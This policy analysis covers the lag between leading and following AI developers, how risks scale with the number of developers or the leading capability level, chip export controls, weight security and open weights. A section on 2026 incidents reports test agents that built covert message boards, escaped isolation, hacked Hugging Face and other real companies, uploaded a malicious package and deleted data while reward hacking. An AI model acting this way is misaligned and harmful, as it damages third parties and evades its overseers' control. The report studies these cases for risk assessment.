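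Distillation saves more, because the follower avoids much of the cost of discovering how to produce good outputs. But the follower needs access to the stronger model, so it cannot start until the leader opens the model to customers. A company that keeps a model internal, or restricts it as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, delays distillation.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else pays only to run the model, not to train it. According to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With two Chinese open-weight models, it cost $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro)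 and an estimated $46 (GLM-5.2).

Theft can cut a follower's lag to zero by giving it the leader's current model, even before release. Falling training costs could not provide that model so soon. Security measures, export controls and limits on publication are each meant to restrict one or more of these ways of catching up.

### Measured lags in 2026

Most measurements compare open-weight with closed models, since outsiders can test both. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the time between its release and the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal score. Epoch AI averages the gap on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human would need. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those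 with private ones. AISI and Epoch AI have also measured cyber ability alone.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, at release of the weights | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 175 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
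| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, perhaps because the followers' models have seen the questions or similar ones. Raschka's shortest figures also apply only to a single day, since the lag grows daily until a better open model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days had grown to 93 by 3 December. Moonshot's own lag was shorter than 64 days, because the company had released the model in October and published the weights only later.

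The gap between leaders and followers shows no clear trend. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same, with Moonshot's model performing about as well as one that Anthropic released in June.

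A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the frontier jumps in the meantime. AISI found GLM-5.2 only four months behind on narrow cyber tasks, where it matched models from February. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in April with some of the largest gains AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, accordingly judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Customers see this performance effect in the tasks that the best models make possible. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

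The lag of open-weight models is a fair proxy for the lag of Chinese models, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. China has done this with much less hardware than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Followers have caught up sooner than the formula allows on most estimates of g. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K2.5 scored 148. To match GPT-5 that quickly with an eleventh of the compute, and without shortcuts, Moonshot would have needed the compute requirement to fall by a factor of about 170 a year, nearly three times the highest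 published estimate.

Part of the discrepancy may be measurement error, as Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Compute is also only loosely related to ability among the leaders. By a similarly speculative estimate, xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, several times as much as OpenAI did for GPT-5, and Grok 4 scored 147. The rest of the discrepancy probably comes from distillation, shared methods and tuning to benchmarks, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

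## Which risks grow with the number of developers and which with the leading level

When followers trail the leaders by only a few months, a danger that first appears in one frontier model soon appears in several. Limiting the number of developers helps most when harm needs only one careless or hostile actor among many, while limiting how far the leaders advance helps most when a single very capable system is enough to cause it.

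Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race and release unsafe systems. These figures are expert judgments, and the first category mixes misuse, accidents and loss of control, so it gives little help in choosing between the two limits.

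*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates each risk separately under four possible futures. The second column of the table below groups those futures by the limit they impose.

| Future | Limit | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt at the frontier | Level | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| One American national project | Numbers | High | Low | High | High |
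| Light regulation, much as today | Neither | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other | Level, through fear | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours the halt, so its good ratings are unsurprising. The two middle rows are more informative. Moving from many developers to one lowers the misuse rating from high to low, leaves loss of control high and makes war more likely. It also raises the risk of lock-in, in which harmful values or an authoritarian regime become permanent, because so few people would control the technology.

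### Misuse by outsiders

An attacker who wants AI help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs access to a capable model but doesn't need to develop one. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports a case described by Google's security researchers. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of instructions, and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. An earlier report by the same researchers, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it at industrial scale.

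The risk of misuse depends on how many people can use a capable model without effective safeguards. A single company that publishes its model's weights gives this access to everyone with suitable hardware, while twenty companies that screen their customers well may give it to almost nobody. Limiting the number of developers therefore reduces misuse indirectly, by leaving fewer companies that might publish weights, leak them or sell access carelessly.

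Limiting the leading level prevents misuse more directly than limiting the number of developers, because nobody can misuse an ability that no model has, but the limit has to come before a model gains that ability. It is too late for credential theft, though perhaps not for the most dangerous kinds of biological design. Barnett and Scher doubt that better defences could make up for wide access to biological design abilities, since they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

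### One careless release is enough

Suppose several scientists could each publish a risky discovery, and all of them care only about the common good. Each estimates, with some error, whether publication would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the discovery comes out as soon as the most optimistic of them favours it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such a group will act more often than is optimal. Publishing model weights fits this pattern well, because one developer can do it alone and nobody can undo it.

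In the simplest version, each of n developers has the same chance p of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, and they judge independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, a single developer gives a risk of 2%, five give 9.6% and thirty give 45%.

Real developers differ in how careful they are. If a reckless developer with a p of 20% joins five careful ones at 2%, the risk rises from 9.6% to 28%. Removing one of the careful five then lowers it only to 26%. Limiting the number of developers without regard to their conduct may therefore reduce the risk very little.

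Developers also do not judge independently, because they read the same research, hire from one another and use some of the same outside testers. If their judgements were identical, P would equal p however many developers there were. If thirty developers share a single judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, P is half of 2% plus half of 45%, or about 24%.

Correlation between developers' judgements leaves the expected number of careless releases unchanged at n × p, or 0.6 for thirty developers. But the releases happen together, since every developer releases when the shared judgement is wrong. This reduces the expected damage if the first release does all of it, but not if each further release adds more.

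Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages agents from acting alone, rather than a reduction in the number of agents. The agents could decide together, each could treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting, or they could defer to a common institution. A joint board with a veto over releases would reduce the risk from thirty developers to nearly the risk from one. It would also block the occasional developer who was right to disagree with the rest.

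### Loss of control needs only one developer

Developers lose control of a model when it acts against their intentions and they cannot stop it. This can happen even if a developer has no rivals, nobody steals the model and no customers use it. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model may learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. A weak model might copy an answer from a website, while a stronger model has more ways to do this, including breaking into other people's computers.

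Using AI to do AI research adds to the risk, even within a single company. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. Even without competitors, a company could improve its models faster than its staff learned to understand them.

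The number of developers still matters because control may fail at any of them, and the formula for careless releases applies here too. But a limit that reduced thirty developers to one would not lower the remaining developer's risk, which would keep growing as its models advanced.

### Models that attacked real systems in 2026

The strongest evidence on loss of control comes from cybersecurity tests, in which models from four leading companies attacked computers outside the test. OpenAI's case was the most serious. In May and June 2026 the company began training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Many of the agents, copies of a model that each work on a task, were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found that they could leave files in a program that supplied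 their software packages, and they used it as a message board and to fetch web pages. OpenAI rebuilt the program after an outage on 4 July and happened to erase the board, then resumed testing without understanding what the board had been for.

By 8 July the agents had a new one. Their task was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents looked for solutions elsewhere, and used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to take control of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

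Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), focusing on the week of 7 to 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, after agents had turned back to the company's internal network.

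Most of the agents already had the correct answer. They carried on because they had read that the benchmark also checks how a model found it, though OpenAI's version did not. Some agents refused to take part, writing in their reasoning that the hacking was unethical.

OpenAI concluded that the models had learned to cheat for rewards, persist with impossible tasks, communicate without permission and adopt goals from one another. It also blamed its own testing, which lacked the safeguards on its public products. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

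Several of the other incidents trace back to one contractor, Irregular, which tests models for the leading companies. It designed an exercise in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from an invented company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the invented name matched a real web domain, and the test environment had internet access. A few models attacked the real company instead of the simulated one. Such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

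Anthropic found four incidents involving its own models, all in tests built by the same outside partner. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, assumed the exercise covered it, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third parties' systems but stopped when it worked out they were real.

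In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points within the recorded incident and strengthened the signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic instead attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. METR is to investigate these cases independently.

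Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during Irregular's security tests (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and it stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Google said that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment and that the model had caused no damage (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*). Anthropic had taken a similar view of its own cases before it ran its experiments.

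Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved similarly to other companies' models, and promised a full account after the investigation.

Government testers had the same trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gives models open internet access and switches off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July. None of these attacks succeeded. The models involved included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

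### Whether the leaders or common practice failed

The incidents reported by four companies are not four independent pieces of evidence, because much of the total comes from one badly chosen name and one open connection. The target lacked several common protections, and Irregular says that most frontier models could easily exploit it. Isolating the test network and checking names before each run would fix the problem without limiting the number of developers or the level of their models.

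OpenAI's case differs because its agents found their own way out, combining previously unknown flaws to get through a barrier the company had tested. That takes a very capable model, so the case is better evidence that the danger grows with the leading level. It also centred on an internal model and happened before any release, so a rule that applied only to releases would have come too late. A limit on the number of developers wouldn't have helped either, since OpenAI, like Anthropic, Google and Meta, is among the companies it would most likely leave in business.

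More advanced models do not always behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. If the improvement is real, training and monitoring can make dangerous acts rarer while growing ability makes each one more harmful. The argument over limiting the leading level is about which effect is larger.

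The incidents provide far less evidence about followers. A company learns of such behaviour only if it looks for it, as Anthropic did when it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the public learns of it only if the company then says so. Google had judged that its case did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and it confirmed the incidents after a newspaper had reported them. The Decoder reports that METR had also documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

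Silence from smaller developers is therefore weak evidence that they are careful. Their models are also not far behind. In August 2026 OpenAI expected many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon reach capabilities comparable to its own.

Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. This is one company leader's forecast, and the 2026 cases neither confirm nor refute it, but they do support his narrower point that the failure was not OpenAI's alone.

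### Racing and cut corners

A careful developer may take fewer precautions if it expects a rival to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a game in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

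A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. The cost is a loss of d in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. Gain and cost balance when e × s/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

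s = µ / (n × e)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − s:

| Enmity and maximum skill | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It is lower in the last row because skill varies more there, so a team gains less by skimping on safety.

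The model's least expected result is that danger tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. The danger is zero if they know neither team's skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak compensates by dropping precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops some too. The summary of *Racing to the precipice* states this as a general tendency, but learning the rival's skill can also lower the danger. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the danger is 56% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if each knows both.

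When every team's skill is public, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Teams further back have no effect, so additional teams add danger only by making a close second more likely. In this version of the model, limiting the number of developers doesn't change the winner's safety if it only removes teams behind the second, but it makes the leader more careful if it widens the lead.

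These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the first AI decides the outcome, so a team that comes second gains nothing. It also assumes that safety precautions only slow a team down, although customers may prefer a reliable product and an accident can cause long delays. The teams choose once, with no regulator, inspection or agreement between them. The danger also depends on e and µ, which nobody has measured for real companies. For instance, if no team knows any team's skill, including its own, adding teams brings no danger until n × e exceeds µ.

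AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* notes that developers' incentives may not amount to such a race, but that companies that believe they are in one may speed up anyway. A careful company with a clear lead could take its time, as the model also implies, but the outcome would then depend on that one company's caution.

Developers' conduct gives mixed evidence on whether rivalry makes them rush. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations before a model's release, which suggests haste but doesn't prove that rivalry causes it. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind, even though its competitors were under no obligation to wait.

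### Fear between states

Military instability depends on both the number of rivals and the gap between them. If n states have powerful military AI, n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them might fight, which is one pair for two states and ten for five. Some new holders may also control their systems poorly, as Sagan argued about new nuclear states. Both points favour limiting how many states have such AI.

But a state that keeps its rival out may frighten it into acting first. Barnett and Scher expect that countries may interfere with a rival's AI projects if they fear the rival will gain a decisive military advantage. This helps explain why they rate the risk of war as high under an American national project, even though that arrangement has the fewest developers.

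They give the same rating to a balance based on threats of sabotage. That balance holds only if each project is secure enough to keep its models from terrorists, yet open enough for foreign governments to monitor its progress and sabotage it. An actual attack could also escalate.

A limit on how far the leaders advance removes the motive for striking first if it binds all the rivals and each can check that the others comply. If a government restrains only its own companies, a rival may overtake them, which would give the restrained state a reason to attack.

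## Restricting chips, model weights and training methods

A newcomer can reach the frontier by training its own model, which takes chips and knowledge of the methods, or by obtaining a model someone else has trained. Measures to limit the number of developers are meant to block these routes, but their targets differ. American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, while the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is aimed at terrorists and criminals. A measure can fail against one target and still work against the other.

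### Choke points in the chip supply chain

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading AI chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced lithography machines. Tokyo Electron in Japan supplies other essential tools, and three firms produce almost all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Belfield finds this supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

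A few governments acting together can therefore cut a country off from new chips. Chips are much harder to control further down the supply chain, where server makers build them into computers and sell these to data centres and cloud companies, which may resell them or rent them out. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips reach China from "our customers' customers' customer", according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

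### What the United States has restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, has widened its chip controls intermittently since October 2022. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred. The rule would have limited how many countries, including friendly ones, could host a frontier-scale cluster. It also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP.

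Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS repealed most of it in November 2026, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule was the widest American attempt to limit the number of countries with frontier computing power, but it was never enforced, so it offers no evidence on whether such a limit works.

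In December 2025, before policy towards China tightened, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one generation behind the best, to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* show approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. If each of Tencent's chips sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under eight days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

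Chinese companies can also rent chips that they are barred from buying. Earlier controls applied to physical shipments, so a Chinese developer could use American chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. A BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026 to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

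The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Even at top speed, that many chips would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese customers can still rent enough chips to run models or train small ones, but not enough in one place for a frontier training run. BIS counts data centres as one if they are linked to share their work, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster on paper.

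The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as likely points of diversion. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users.

### Finding chips after the sale

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, is accused of helping to move restricted chips to China. Huang testified that Nvidia tried to inspect its shipments, that Megaspeed blocked some of the checks, and that Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-sale list. He said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, though he conceded others had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Justice Department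 is also investigating. Inspection is difficult partly because new servers can stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

Location checks could do some of this work automatically. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so

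greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key to make it seem closer. A chip that is switched off sends no reply, so officials would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to inspect.

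The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Nvidia privately told the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, that the requirements were technically feasible, even as the industry opposed the bill, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, identifies two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead of location checks, and an owner who expects an audit has time to move the evidence. The department would also have up to a year to impose any requirement. The objection about audits is sound, since nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice visits for the same reason.

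### Three bills in the defence package

Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Senator Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. His was the last approval leaders needed to add the bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. None of the three bills was law on 5 December.

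| Bill | What it would restrict | Whom it would exclude | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, and remote use of advanced chips abroad | China and other "countries of concern" | At least 18 months; Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips without location tracking or stock checks | Smugglers and their customers | Requirements within a year of enactment |
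| MATCH Act | Sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Chinese chipmakers | Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls |

The AI Overwatch Act would put the present ban on Blackwell sales into law, so that a president could not lift it by granting licences. Chinese firms that cannot buy foreign chips have a strong incentive to make their own, and the MATCH Act would make that harder by withholding the machines they need. Negotiators softened the bill, however, and ASML could still service restricted tools in China with American permission. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

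### How much delay the controls have bought

Nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have advanced with free access to chips, so the evidence on the effect of export controls is indirect. China has received only about a tenth of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, but higher American spending would explain part of China's low share even without controls. The stronger evidence is that Chinese companies pay smugglers and rent capacity abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if they could easily get good chips at home.

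Despite the scarcity of chips, the best Chinese models trail the American leaders by only months. One explanation is that better algorithms and distillation make up for missing chips. Another is that Chinese developers may have obtained restricted chips. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had Nvidia GB300 systems, which are Blackwell-generation hardware under export control. If he is right, the controls leak, and Moonshot's progress is little evidence of what tight controls would do.

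Under the follower-lag formula, a control that halves a follower's compute delays it by roughly ln 2 / ln g years, where g is again the factor by which cost falls each year. That is about 7.6 months when g is 3, and 3.6 months when g is 10. The delay reaches years only if the control cuts compute much further, or if the follower can't make up the loss by copying.

### Whether controls protect safety or an American lead

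Critics who think that export controls serve national advantage more than safety can easily find evidence. The Senate hearing on 3 December was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). BIS (2026) presents its new rule as protecting American national security while promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology. In the five diversion-risk countries, the rule exempts buyers with an American parent company from the licence requirement, subject to reporting. Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

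Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a related criticism in an interview with Wiblin. She sees little clarity or agreement in Washington on what the controls are for. Hostility to China was one of the few things politicians shared, so a policy that hurt China could win support without a clear goal or any way to tell if it was succeeding.

A control can reduce the number of frontier developers even if that isn't its purpose, but its purpose affects whom it excludes. American controls sort developers by nationality, so they would shut out a careful Chinese laboratory but let a careless American one buy as many chips as it can afford. Selling licensed H200s to China makes sense if the aim is revenue or influence, but it makes very little sense if the aim is to keep the number of frontier developers low.

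Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is an attempt to sort by conduct instead. A state could import state-of-the-art chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would grow in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity in a registry.
2. Owners document each transfer, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips themselves.
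4. The agreement extends to support the international agency's own monitoring.

A government that refused oversight would be excluded only until it accepted, which gives it a reason to join, whereas the NPT fixed its list of nuclear-weapon states for good. The scheme's weak point is that the United States and its allies would control nearly all the chips at the start, so China would have to trust them to honour a certificate issued to Beijing. Belfield also admits that the plan would be much less appealing if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to train across scattered data centres. The rate of algorithmic progress since 2024 casts doubt on the assumption that algorithms will not improve significantly.

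### Protecting weights from theft

The nonproliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* combines chip tracking, protection of model weights, and what Hendrycks and colleagues call AI safeguards, which are technical measures that stop a model from helping an attacker who gets access to it through normal channels. The plan only has to keep out criminals and terrorists because it relies on the threat of sabotage to deter great powers.

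That affects how much security a company needs. The research organisation RAND defined five levels of protection for model weights in 2024. At the third level, a company can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees. The fourth and fifth are meant to withstand the intelligence services of the most capable states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached even the third, and that companies would probably need help from their governments to reach the highest levels.

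Security staff can limit how many people have access to the weights and cap the rate at which data leaves the servers. Copying a terabyte takes 28 hours at ten megabytes a second, but nearly four months at a hundred kilobytes a second. The slower copy gives staff many more chances to notice the theft, and followers may have caught up before it finishes. Since stealing weights only saves a thief the time needed to catch up, weight security delays a well-funded competitor by a few months, and a criminal group that could never have trained the model by far longer. It is hard to say how many thieves it has stopped, since neither victims nor thieves have much reason to disclose successful thefts.

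### Secret methods and measures against distillation

A developer that keeps its training methods secret excludes everyone outside the company, at least until an employee leaves or another team finds the same methods. Secrecy costs almost nothing, which helps explain why the leading companies have largely stopped publishing. It also has the least evidence behind it of these restrictions, because outsiders cannot tell whether a follower failed because it lacked a method or because it lacked chips.

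Keeping a model's weights and training methods secret doesn't prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's outputs. A company can make distillation harder by verifying its customers' identities, limiting the number of queries per account, watching for accounts that ask thousands of similar questions, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful material for training a copy. None of these measures is foolproof, because the copier's questions look much like an ordinary business's and can be spread over many accounts.

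Refusals may protect particular skills from being copied better than any of these measures protect the model as a whole. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. Tests by the British and American governments fit this account. Kimi K3 scored 32% on hacking tasks, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never managed to run code of its own choosing in 41 tasks on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, according to TechInformed. The strongest comparison models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

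The distillation charge is still unproven, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. Whatever held Kimi K3 back in July was no longer holding back its successor in October.

### Open weights, and a model with one skill reduced

According to Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when Moonshot released it. A company that keeps its weights private excludes everyone who cannot train an equal model, but only until another company publishes the weights of one. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and five months later another company published the weights of a model with equal hacking abilities.

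Supporters of open weights argue that limits on publication would be draconian and wouldn't work. They also argue that open models help defenders. Moonshot says these models let more organisations check their own software for flaws, which matters to those that can't send their code to a foreign company or can't afford the best closed model. This argument has force, because Anthropic chose which defenders got access to Mythos Preview first.

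One argument against open weights is that attackers can remove a model's safeguards after its release. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) notes that a regulator who would approve a closed model may therefore never be able to approve the same model with open weights. Attackers had less to remove from Kimi K3, whose safeguards, the government testers found, did not stop it from attempting attacks. Publishing weights is also irreversible. In June 2026 the US government banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos for a few weeks, which was possible because the weights were on Anthropic's servers. It could not have done the same to a model that people had already downloaded.

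The hardware needed to run the largest open models excludes hobbyists, but not a criminal group that can rent a server by the hour. A model with three trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K3 and its successor, takes up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fills the memory of more than twenty H200 chips.

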